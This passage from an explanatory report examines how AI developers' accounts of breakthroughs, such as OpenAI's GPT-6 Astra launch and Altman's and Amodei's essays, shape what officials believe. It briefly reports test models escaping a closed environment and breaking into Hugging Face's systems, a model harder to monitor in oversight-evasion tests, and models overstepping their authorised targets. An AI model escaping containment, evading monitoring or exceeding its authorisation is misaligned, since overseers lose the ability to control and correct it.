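# How AI developers' own accounts of their breakthroughs shape what policymakers believe

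## What is a milestone narrative?

A milestone narrative is an AI developer's own account of what its breakthrough was, what it means and what should follow. Developers, the companies that build advanced AI models, usually describe their breakthroughs before anyone else does, and often only they have the evidence. When OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it wrote in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC-AGI-3 tests how well AI masters unfamiliar games. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model had scored 99.9% under one set of conditions and 62.7% under another, and added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", or artificial general intelligence.

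Both scores are correct. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models. Its tasks are turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. Astra's scores differ because it was tested under two setups. A setup is the tools, instructions, number of attempts and computing budget that a model has during a test. Under the standard setup, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra carried forward written notes that it chose to keep. In the other setup, features that OpenAI designed preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. ARC Prize treats the first setup as a test of how models compare on equal terms, and the second as a test of how well a model does with features its developer built for it. A benchmark is saturated when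 the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them, and OpenAI's word "saturates" is accurate only for the second setup.

A milestone is an event that someone presents as a marked advance in what AI can do. It may be a won match, a record score like GPT-6 Astra's, or a decision to withhold a model as dangerous, such as Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The narrative adds a claim about what the event means and what should follow. Fried (2026) writes in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters Astra might mark the arrival of AGI. As for what should follow, OpenAI invited customers to delegate more work to the model but kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

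The claim about AGI depends on how AGI is defined. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's long-standing goal as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. A model could meet one definition without meeting the other.

Much of the support for a milestone narrative is self-reported evidence, meaning results that the developer produced, selected and published about its own system. For example, OpenAI built a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. It reported that Astra never did so, and that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48% of the time. An independent assessment, such as ARC Prize's scoring, is a test or review by a body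 that the developer does not control, even if the developer supplies the access. A system card, the document in which a developer reports its own tests of a model's abilities and risks at release, can contain both kinds of evidence. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published by OpenAI, has more than seventy pages, a few of which cover alignment and monitoring tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and alignment tests by Apollo Research, another outside evaluator.

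### The forms and their readers

Books and films bring the story to the general public, including officials who follow AI only loosely. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote *The Coming Wave* (2023) for this audience, and the documentary *AlphaGo* (2017) follows DeepMind's team through a match against a Go champion.

Chief executives write essays for the same public. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two from the autumn of 2024: *The Intelligence Age*, about a thousand words by Sam Altman of OpenAI, and *Machines of Loving Grace*, about ten thousand by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Neither announced a product or a technical finding. Barkett finds that the essays differ in tone but both present AGI as inevitable and its developers as indispensable to a good outcome. Barkett acknowledges that a close reading of two texts cannot show whether they persuaded anyone.

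A launch event is for journalists, and through them for customers and investors. OpenAI held a closed press briefing for Astra and gave the technology news site VentureBeat its launch materials in advance. Franzen reports that OpenAI called Astra "the world's best computer use model" in those materials. Critics may have to wait longer for access. Marcus (2026) complained in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that "enthusiasts got an advance look; skeptics did not", and called this a sound marketing strategy that often misleads. System cards, by contrast, suit specialists such as safety researchers and regulators' technical staff.

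Developers reach officials directly through testimony and private briefings. *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories*, in Oxford Political Review, gives examples of both. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief, Sam Altman, testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee, where Senator John Kennedy asked him to "tell us how to get this right". Before the hearing, Altman had led a discussion for members of Congress and demonstrated ChatGPT live, and many of them reportedly reacted as though they had seen a magic show. That September Senator Chuck Schumer held a closed-door summit on regulating AI, and thirteen of its 22 reported attendees were technology chief executives. Private briefings are the hardest of all these forms for outsiders to check, because critics can compare a published score with later tests but seldom have any record of what a developer showed legislators behind closed doors.

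### Why developers speak first

Before release, the developer controls who can use the model, has the logs of what it did, and knows which attempts failed. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety tests after it determined that the model's hacking abilities could reach the "critical" level in the company's own risk policy. The public could not make that judgement independently because it did not have access to Astra.

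Some of this advantage lasts after release. ARC Prize ran the 99.9% test itself and still could not see the hidden reasoning that the setup preserved between moves. A developer that tests its own model also decides how many of the results to publish. ARC Prize published Astra's scores at six levels of reasoning effort, meaning how much computation the model spends on thinking. With OpenAI's features switched on, all six scores fell between 96.7% and 99.9%, so choosing the best one for a headline changed little. Under the standard setup they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and a reader who saw only the top score would not have known how much it depended on effort.

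The law does little to change this order of events. Constantin (2026) pointed out at the launch, in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, that the US government's pre-release review is voluntary and does not clear models for release, and that Europe has no pre-release check. Officials also have fewer technical staff of their own to ask, which Oxford Political Review traces to decades of outsourcing that began in the 1980s. Barkett argues that journalists, critics and regulators find claims about today's systems harder to contest than claims about earlier digital technologies, because almost nobody outside a few firms understands what the systems can do. This argument fits the weeks before a release better than the months after it, when any subscriber can try the model.

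### Several audiences at once

Whoever first describes a model is addressing audiences that want different things. Investors look for future revenue and a lead over competitors. Customers want a tool that works and stays within bounds. Recruits want important work, and governments want to know about threats, jobs and national advantage. A developer that stresses its model's hacking ability may interest a defence ministry but alarm a regulator. Stressing caution may reassure a bank but put off an engineer who wants to work at the frontier.

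When OpenAI launched Astra, it called it its "most aligned model", meaning the one that best does what people intend. But on the same day, Fried reports, the company acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. Developers face some discipline when they speak publicly, since a regulator can read what they tell investors, but not when they give private briefings.

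One can read all such accounts as ordinary commercial signalling, in which talk of inevitability supports a developer's valuation and humanitarian language keeps regulators friendly. Barkett accepts this reading but argues that the essays also help create the authority their writers then draw on.

### Promises that help to make themselves true

Sociologists studied this process long before today's AI developers existed, in a field called the sociology of expectations. In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) followed expectations through a research project at the company Akzo, the rise of membrane technology and the worldwide race for high-definition television. Van Lente's central claim is that promises turn into requirements. When someone says that a technology will be possible, managers and funders who believe it protect and fund the project, and the promised performance becomes a target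 the project has to meet. *Promises Past and Future*, a study of gene therapy, quotes Van Lente as saying that expectations "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions".

Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, add that promises matter most before a technology reaches the market, when nobody has yet shown its value but investment has to continue. The usual reference for the general argument is *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006). *Beyond the hype*, a study of AI and robotics in healthcare, summarises the argument by calling expectations "performative", meaning that they guide research and attract the interest and money it depends on.

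Advanced AI fits this pattern well because a developer has to persuade somebody to pay for computing power before it can show what that power will produce. OpenAI, for example, says it trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computing. If the promise brings in the money for computing power, and that power yields the capability, the promise has helped to make itself true. But *Beyond the hype* describes cycles in which expectations become too optimistic and a field stalls once the excitement has gone.

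This research explains why a developer would make large promises whether or not they were accurate, but an official cannot use it to tell which ones are accurate. *The UK COVID-19 contact tracing app*, which draws on the same literature, states that the literature contains no claims about the technology itself, but warns that "breakthrough narratives" can over-emphasise benefits and hide uncertainty.

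Since 2024 a group of researchers has studied the political side of the subject under the name hype studies. In *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* (Hendrix, 2026), two of the group's founders, Jascha Bareis and Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, discuss who has the power to create hype. Chief executives have the standing and the platforms to influence investors and regulators, and journalists who need clicks repeat their forecasts. Bareis adds that critics spread the forecasts too, because a rebuttal also takes up attention.

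In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) coined the term "deep hype" for promises so far in the future that almost nobody can verify them now, which lets them hold attention and investment for longer than ordinary hype. The term fits Amodei's essay, with its prospect of doubled human lifespans, better than it fits a milestone such as a match or a score, which has a date and can be examined by other people. Belsunces Gonçalves also described AGI as technically infeasible, but that position looks weaker now that ARC Prize has found that Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of its levels.

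### Capability, risk and control

A developer's account can make separate claims about what a model can do, how dangerous it is, and whether anyone can control it. Each claim can be overstated or understated, even if the others are accurate.

| Claim | Example from the Astra launch | Overstated if | Understated if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: what the model can do | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | the skill does not carry over to ordinary work | a poor test setup hides the skill |
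| Risk: what harm could follow | "critical" level of hacking ability | real defences would stop the attacks | testers miss attacks that a determined user would find |
| Control: whether the developer can keep the model within bounds and notice when it strays | 0% of cases beyond the authorised target | the model behaves worse outside the test | the test is harsher than real use |

Marcus was impressed by Astra's capabilities but expects it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. If he is right, its near-perfect score on closed puzzle games overstates its ability. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had raised the opposite problem, arguing that the official test setup made GPT-5.6 Sol look far weaker than it was. The two settings retained the model's reasoning and condensed long histories. With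 them on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making this argument, but ARC Prize now reports results with such features beside its standard ones, which suggests that the complaint had substance.

News coverage can overcorrect. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) rightly points out the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%. A harness is the software in a test setup. But the headline gives the model too little credit, because 62.7% was itself a record under standard conditions. Constantin also reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, which shows that outside testers have to correct their figures too.

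The evidence on risk came from tests led by experts. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. These results show what Astra can do, but the harm that follows also depends on who gets access and how fast defenders repair the flaws. A developer can exaggerate the danger, and some critics regard such warnings as marketing. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, asks why pessimistic accounts of AI have performed so well. A developer can also understate the danger if its testers give up sooner than a patient attacker would.

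Control is the hardest of the three to establish from a single figure. A model that never oversteps in 100 independent trials could still have a true overstepping rate of about 3%, at 95% confidence, and that holds only for situations like those in the test. OpenAI designed its test in response to an incident it had disclosed in July 2026, in which models it was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The finding that Astra is harder to monitor comes partly from tests of deliberate evasion. OpenAI says the model still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks, so everyday monitoring may work better than those tests suggest.

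Coyne (2026), in *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, a policy memo for public bodies, recommends asking what a company claims, how convincing its evidence is and whether independent evaluations exist. These questions work for claims about capability, risk and control. Coyne also advises "a high measure of skepticism" towards companies' claims about what their products can do, which guards only against overstatement. An official who applied that skepticism to everything a developer publishes would have discounted OpenAI's report that Astra was harder to monitor, which OpenAI had little commercial reason to invent.

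## How do developers describe their own breakthroughs?

The best-known milestone narrative before ChatGPT is the March 2016 Go match in which AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the Korean player Lee Sedol by four games to one. Lee was one of the greatest players of the time, and most people had expected him to win. More than 200 million people watched the match. *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (Boine, 2026) takes many of its facts about AlphaGo from DeepMind's own web page. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue had won at chess by examining about 200 million positions a second. The number of possible Go positions is roughly a 1 followed by 170 zeros, far too many for that method. DeepMind instead trained neural networks on expert games, had the program play itself millions of times, and combined the networks with a search of possible moves.

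A human player had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing AlphaGo's Move 37 in the second game. That figure is self-reported, since it came from AlphaGo's own model of how people play. Lee won the fourth game with Move 78, which AlphaGo had rated about equally unlikely, but Move 37 became more famous. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in Wuzhen, China, where the authorities had forbidden live coverage. Ke said AlphaGo had still played quite like a human the year before and was now "like a god of Go". Both matches later became reference points for Chinese and American policy.

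In early 2016, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, described AlphaGo's methods as general-purpose and hoped to use them one day on problems such as climate modelling and disease. After AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, he said machines were still a long way from the full range of human intellectual abilities. He wrote little about risk or who should control such systems. That was reasonable for a program that could only play Go, but it left readers to guess what effects a more general program would have.

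DeepMind's scientific papers used stronger words. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, objects to a 2017 paper that described a successor program as "superhuman" and as working "without human knowledge", although people who understood the game had designed it. "Superhuman" was accurate for the program's results at Go, but the objection to "without human knowledge" is fair. The phrase meant that the program had learned without records of human games, and a reader outside the field could easily take it to mean much more.

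The documentary *AlphaGo* tells the story through its people, especially Lee, whose distress and single win take up much of the film. Viewers learn more about how it felt to lose to a machine than about how the machine worked or what it cost to build.

Suleyman, who by 2023 was running a different AI company, uses AlphaGo for another purpose in *The Coming Wave*. He treats the match as early evidence that AI can find ideas people have missed for centuries, then asks how anyone could contain AI and synthetic biology once they spread. He defines containment as the ability to limit a technology, or shut it down, at any stage. He titled one chapter "Containment Is Not Possible" and a later one "Containment Must Be Possible", and he ends with ten steps towards it. AlphaGo supports his point about surprising ability much better than his point about containment, because it played only Go, it ran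 on its owner's computers, and DeepMind retired it from competition in 2017.

### A launch post and its correction

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a model that generates video, on 30 September 2025, together with an app for sharing the results. Altman (2025) announced it on his own blog. He wrote that it felt to many at OpenAI like the "ChatGPT for creativity" moment, and that creativity could be about to go through "a Cambrian explosion". He gave no test results and offered as evidence only that the staff had enjoyed using it.

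Altman was more open about risk than advertisements usually are. He admitted "some trepidation", warned that Sora could become addictive or help bullies, and described a bad outcome in which everyone watches an endless feed of low-grade video tuned to hold their attention. In his account, OpenAI keeps control. He promised that if most users did not feel after six months that Sora had improved their lives, the company would make significant changes, and would close the service if those failed. He did not say how OpenAI would measure this or whether it would publish the result.

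The launch post contains nothing about copyright. Within four days Altman announced that the owners of fictional characters would get more control over how those characters are used, and that OpenAI would "have to somehow make money for video generation". He added that the company had "of course" discussed these matters at length before the launch. So OpenAI knew about the problem that film studios and legislators were most likely to raise, and left it out of the announcement.

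### "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman had published a much broader essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, in June 2025. It begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and nothing that crosses it can get back out. Altman wrote that OpenAI had built systems "smarter than people in many ways." He said that agents that do real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, that systems that "can figure out novel insights" would probably come in 2026, and that robots able to do tasks in the real world might come in 2027.

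The risks he names are serious, though he spends far less time on them than on the benefits. He says whole classes of jobs will disappear, and a small misalignment could do great harm when hundreds of millions of people use the system. He wants developers to solve the alignment problem first, then make superintelligence cheap and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". He also wants society to set broad limits on its use.

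Altman does not explain how anyone would know that the alignment problem had been solved, who would decide, or what OpenAI would do if it had not been. He names no institution through which society would set its limits. He states that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity but gives no source or method, and only OpenAI could have checked that figure at the time.

Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) summarises the thesis of Altman's essay as "AI is all upside", which the essay's passages on jobs and misalignment contradict. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who worries about AI risk, has a better objection in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He argues that Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when the default is that it will not be. Even the sympathetic newsletter Faster, Please! points out, in *Sam Altman's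 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, that the persuasion starts with the essay's title, which makes superintelligence sound manageable and even mundane.

### Amodei's essays from 2024 to 2026

Amodei (2024) also began with the benefits of AI, but explained in *Machines of Loving Grace* why he seldom discussed them. He wrote that AI companies praising AI can "come off like propagandists", and that too much "talking your book" is bad for the soul. His later essays are mostly about AI's dangers.

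In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase that Quartz, a business news site, counted twelve times in the essay. He also warns that nothing in the essay is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood", a caveat that readers may well forget even if they remember the phrase.

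In January 2026, Amodei asked for limited rules and wrote that anything more would need stronger evidence of imminent danger. By June he thought Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld because of its hacking ability, provided that evidence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed that governments regulate the most advanced models somewhat like aircraft, with compulsory outside testing and a power to block release.

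In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called on developers to slow down. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that OpenAI's models, in the Hugging Face break-in, had acted together against targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6–12 months a more capable group of such agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

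In November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that includes speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. He also makes his fullest case there for Anthropic as the company to trust. He argues that it would build carefully, show that responsible practices are possible, and so push competitors to adopt them, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He believes that "our track record validates the overall strategy".

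Testing that claim would require a comparison with an AI industry in which Anthropic did not exist, and nobody has one. Amodei cites his experience that when recruits tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, the rivals take an interest in it. He also concedes that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. His candour is useful, but it does not settle whether Anthropic has reduced the risk or added to it.

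### Five recurring devices

Developers often compare a model with a human champion or expert. OpenAI promised that GPT-5 would put "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands", and it had launched GPT-4 with results from the bar exam and sommelier exams. Zhang, Blodgett and Markl (2026), in *A natural language interface for everyday life*, point out that companies describe one popular benchmark, GPQA, as "PhD-level" although doing a PhD has little to do with answering exam questions. Such comparisons help an official who has no other sense of scale. They are most reliable when the person and the machine do the same thing under the same rules, as Lee and AlphaGo did, but a lawyer's work includes much that the bar exam leaves out. Amodei uses a more informative comparison when he cites METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. He reports its estimate that Claude Opus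 4.5 could do tasks that take a person about four hours, with 50% reliability. Unlike "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner", this specifies a task length, a success rate and an outside source.

Developers sometimes also present a single success as evidence of a general ability. Hassabis extended his claims from Go to climate and disease. In June Amodei wrote that Mythos Preview "proves beyond doubt" that AI models are now tools of strategic consequence, and that biological risks may soon follow. The model's hacking results are good evidence for the strategic claim, because states care about hacking, but weak evidence about biology, where an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill. Amodei does present the biological claim as a belief. Google's marketing generalizes further and less carefully. Zhang and colleagues describe a Gemini 3 page that supports the promise "Learn anything"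 with a video of the model turning one scientific paper into 3D graphics.

Developers often describe progress as inevitable, as Altman does with his event horizon. In 2024 Amodei wrote that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable" unless the risks derail it, and in January 2026 he called the coming period "both turbulent and inevitable". By September he was asking developers to slow down, so he evidently does not think the speed is fixed. But he treats it as settled that somebody will build the technology, and in November he described a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". If officials accept this, they will discuss how to build advanced AI, not whether to build it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that nothing about the AI future is inevitable, because regulation shapes what companies find profitable.

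Developers also warn of danger while presenting themselves as fit to manage it. OpenAI did so as early as 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages, and Amodei's November essay is the most developed example. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and boasts of a potential market of $30 trillion. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, criticizes the essay from the other side and stresses Amodei's admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. That admission counts against any developer's claim, including Anthropic's, that it can manage the danger safely.

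Some evidence also supports Amodei. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), whose reporters received his 38-page January essay in advance, he names AI companies as a source of risk. In September he promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and some had started work by November. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have chosen an easier, less intrusive measure.

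Finally, many of these accounts come with a policy request. Anthropic released a legislative proposal alongside the June essay, with tests for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research done by AI. Altman asked for a licensing agency in his 2023 Senate testimony, but his later requests are mostly about construction. In his September 2025 post *Abundant Intelligence*, he wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing power AI might work out how to cure cancer, or might tutor every student on earth. He said nobody wants to choose between them, "so let's go build", but gave no reason to think that 10 gigawatts would be enough for either.

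An official can judge such a request separately from the story around it. Compulsory outside testing could be a good idea even if Amodei is wrong about how soon powerful AI will arrive. It could also cost Anthropic less than its competitors, since Anthropic already does some of what it proposes. That would be a reason to look closely at the details.

### How researchers have studied these accounts

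Zhang, Blodgett and Markl collected as much material as they could find on the websites of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They started from each model's home page and followed links to technical reports, news and blog posts, focusing on models from 2024 and 2025. Each researcher wrote notes on a different part of the collection, and the three agreed on an interpretation in weekly meetings. They chose not to assess whether the companies' claims were true.

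Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that companies list very different activities as if they were items of one kind. GPT-5's listed uses, for example, include both "poetry" and "understanding cancer risk". Benchmark tables have a similar effect, because they reduce a maths contest and a coding test to numbers in a column. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes human activities look like separate skills that a customer can rent. An official who reads such a list can't tell from it which items have good evidence behind them. The method suits a study of how marketing works, but the study doesn't count how often each pattern occurs, and its material is mostly sales copy from a Western, largely American setting. It doesn't cover essays like Amodei's, which includes stated doubts.

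In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) studied how ChatGPT became a sensation. He used archived versions of six companies' chatbot pages, public statements by seventeen prominent technology figures, and 86 *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024, hand-picked from several hundred search results. He identifies four building blocks of the hype. Companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge, as OpenAI did with the invitation "Ask me anything!" when ChatGPT could not look anything up. Journalists and users then dwelt on eerie conversations, the press portrayed competition between technology giants as a battle, and public figures spoke of either salvation or extinction.

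Bareis found that developers were not the source of all the exaggeration. The battle metaphor came more from the newspaper than from the chief executives, and Google's Sundar Pichai told a *Times* interviewer that talk of a "race" sometimes concerned him. However, Bareis defines hype as a promise that is "exaggerated and implausible", so his study cannot show that a hyped claim was accurate. His list of figures also includes Yoshua Bengio, an academic computer scientist who was not selling a chatbot.

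Boine uses case studies, examining the European Union's AI Act as well as AlphaGo. When ChatGPT appeared, the Act's negotiators had little evidence about the harms of general-purpose models. They turned to researchers who believed in scaling laws, the finding, first set out by OpenAI researchers in 2020, that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power. The Act now presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Boine objects that companion chatbots, which can harm teenagers, may fall well below that threshold. Her case study shows that the rule fits the researchers' account of scaling, but it cannot show what the negotiators would have written without hearing that account.

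She also disagrees with critics who think OpenAI only pretends to be building AGI in order to inflate its value. OpenAI's founders set out to build AGI, and most of the early staff joined because they believed in that mission. Their sincerity does not make the forecasts accurate, but it weakens the argument that the forecasts are only advertising.

### Forecasts that came true

In February 2025 Altman asked readers to imagine an AI agent that could do most of what a fairly junior software engineer does, on tasks of up to a couple of days. He expected it to need a lot of supervision and to be "surprisingly bad" at some things. METR's four-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 came within a year, and by late 2026 the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. His forecast of "novel insights" in 2026 has also come true. Astra, for example, discovered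 unknown software flaws, and AI systems have proved theorems that had been open for decades, an ability Amodei included in his description of powerful AI.

Some critics also made predictions, and several of those have held up less well. Thais wrote in 2024 that language models did much worse than people on certain tests of abstract reasoning and planning, which was correct then but is a poor guide to the models of 2026. Zhang and colleagues set aside whether the companies' claims were true, but they assert in their conclusion that AGI is "categorically impossible", which a study of marketing language cannot establish.

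Thais defines hype more usefully than Bareis does, as a claim about AI that lacks proper support from evidence or theory. By this definition, Altman's June 2025 forecast about novel insights could have been hype and still have come true in 2026, because he gave readers little to check it against. Technology executives have made equally confident forecasts that got the timing wrong. Elon Musk of Tesla called self-driving almost a solved problem in 2015, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia said in 2017 that "we can realize this vision right now". An official who judged only by the confident tone could not have told these forecasts from Altman's.

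Some forecasts are worded so that they can never be proved wrong. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that, as he had said in *Machines of Loving Grace*, powerful AI "could be as little as 1 ...", but that it could also be considerably further off. The earlier essay was already fifteen months old, so a reader cannot tell whether the 1–2 years began in 2024 or in 2026. In September 2026 he warned that AI agents could be capable of a botnet attack within 6–12 months. That forecast is easier to check because the period ends between March and September 2027, but a year without such an attack would not prove him wrong, since he said only that agents could be capable of one.

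## Do such accounts change what officials believe?

Developers' accounts reach officials, but there is much less evidence that they change what officials believe. Researchers have counted lobbyists, analysed news coverage and Senate hearings, surveyed officials, and tested what legislators respond to. Nearly all of this work is American, and much of it predates ChatGPT or involves messages that did not come from developers.

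### How the accounts travel

Lobbying is the easiest to count of the ways developers reach officials. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) found that 3,570 people lobbied the US federal government on AI at least once in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Tanglis and O'Grady counted lobbyists whose filings with the House of Representatives mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres, and 90% of those counted for 2025 had mentioned AI itself. They also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, because several clients often hire the same lobbyist. Pairings rose from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025, when corporations or their trade groups accounted for 82% of them.

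These figures show how common lobbying on AI has become, but they are a poor measure of developers' influence. They include lobbyists who mentioned AI once and spent the rest of the year on tax. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, and the top thirty clients include Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association. Microsoft (63), Meta (55) and Google (45) are also on that list. OpenAI and Anthropic are not, although both belong to the Data Center Coalition, which hires its own lobbyists. Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Their count cannot establish that, because it doesn't record what the lobbyists asked for or whether officials listened.

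Officials also read newspapers, which may report a developer's account with or without criticism. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles on AI published between July 2021 and June 2022 in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Coverage was cautious overall. Benefits dominated in 46% of articles and costs in 37%, and journalists expressed disappointment with AI more often than extravagant hope. The balance depended heavily on whom they quoted.

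| People quoted in the article | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the AI product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody invested in it | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Vicsek and colleagues count university researchers as invested if they are working on the system under discussion, so the first row covers more than companies. Journalists also choose sources to suit the story. For example, a reporter covering a new product will call its maker, but one covering a wrongful arrest will probably call someone else. Some articles that quoted only the maker were still critical. In the *New York Times*, 38% of them dwelt mainly on drawbacks, because the journalists added their own criticism, compared with 7% in the *Wall Street Journal*. The study period ended before ChatGPT, after which coverage of AI rose sharply, so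 these percentages may not describe reporting on a launch today.

Of the 35 articles in these newspapers that quoted a politician or another government source, 63% mainly stressed drawbacks. That does not suggest that officials simply repeated what developers said.

AI products are a newer way for developers' accounts to reach officials. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reports on a 2026 survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta Group. In the survey, 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025 and level with experts and web searches. Six in ten use AI at least once a day. They use it for every kind of policy, so these figures do not show that they accept what developers say about AI. But an official who asks a chatbot how capable the newest models are will get the answer from a product that an AI developer built. Finding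 out whether that biases the answer would require a separate test.

### Six Senate hearings

Hearings leave a full public record, so anyone can compare what developers told legislators with what the legislators said afterwards. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach listed the witnesses and the interests they represented, then marked passages of testimony, mostly about three lines long, grouped them into themes, and wrote memos on which understandings of AI the participants shared.

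Leach drew on an older case to interpret the hearings. After a mechanical tomato harvester eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs in California, an organisation representing farm workers sued the university officials who had spent public money on it, and many people dismissed the critics as "antitechnology". Leach wanted to know whether the hearings reflected similar assumptions about progress.

Leach found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up. The first was that AI would bring tremendous benefits in medicine, climate and many other areas. The second was that its development was inevitable, which made attempts to limit it look pointless. The third was that American companies were building technology with American values. Leach calls this third belief "AI nationalism", and it made strict rules look foreign or helpful to China.

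Industry figures and senators often said very similar things. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, said "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker said "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". Rijul Gupta, who runs a company called DeepMedia, warned against copying China's regulations, and Senator Chris Coons asked how to promote AI that strengthens "open markets, open societies, and democracy". Some of the optimism came from people with no AI product to sell. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about AI, estimated the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

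These examples support the claim that senators and industry shared the beliefs, but they do not show who persuaded whom. Booker used the genie image in the first hearing, and Dally used it in the third. Senator Dick Durbin called AI's potential "enormous" in an opening statement, before any witness had spoken. Developers may have reached both senators earlier through launches, newspapers or private meetings, but a study of testimony cannot detect that. Leach also gives representative examples without counts, so a reader cannot tell how often each belief came up or was challenged.

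Leach's figures for the witnesses need correcting. The paper reports that ten of sixteen participants came from industry, but its appendix lists 21 people. Eight are labelled only "tech industry", three have that label and another, such as academia, and two are labelled as formerly in the industry. Industry's share was therefore between 38% (eight people) and 62% (thirteen), depending on the definition, and the abstract's word "overwhelmingly" is too strong.

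The wider counts also classify critics of the industry as industry witnesses. Marcus is one of the eleven because he has founded AI companies, but he told the senators that the big technology companies' plan "boils down to 'Trust us'" and asked why anyone should. Only two of the 21 witnesses, Altman and Amodei, led companies whose main business is building advanced models.

Leach writes as an open critic of the industry, describing AI models as systems that copy and do not learn, and predicting that the technology will never live up to the promises made for it. The title's word "misunderstandings" depends partly on that view, which is less plausible now that AI systems prove new theorems. Leach's standpoint may also explain why the list of shared beliefs omits danger, although participants talked about it constantly. Senator Josh Hawley, for example, wondered in the first hearing whether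 AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb.

### What the senators proposed

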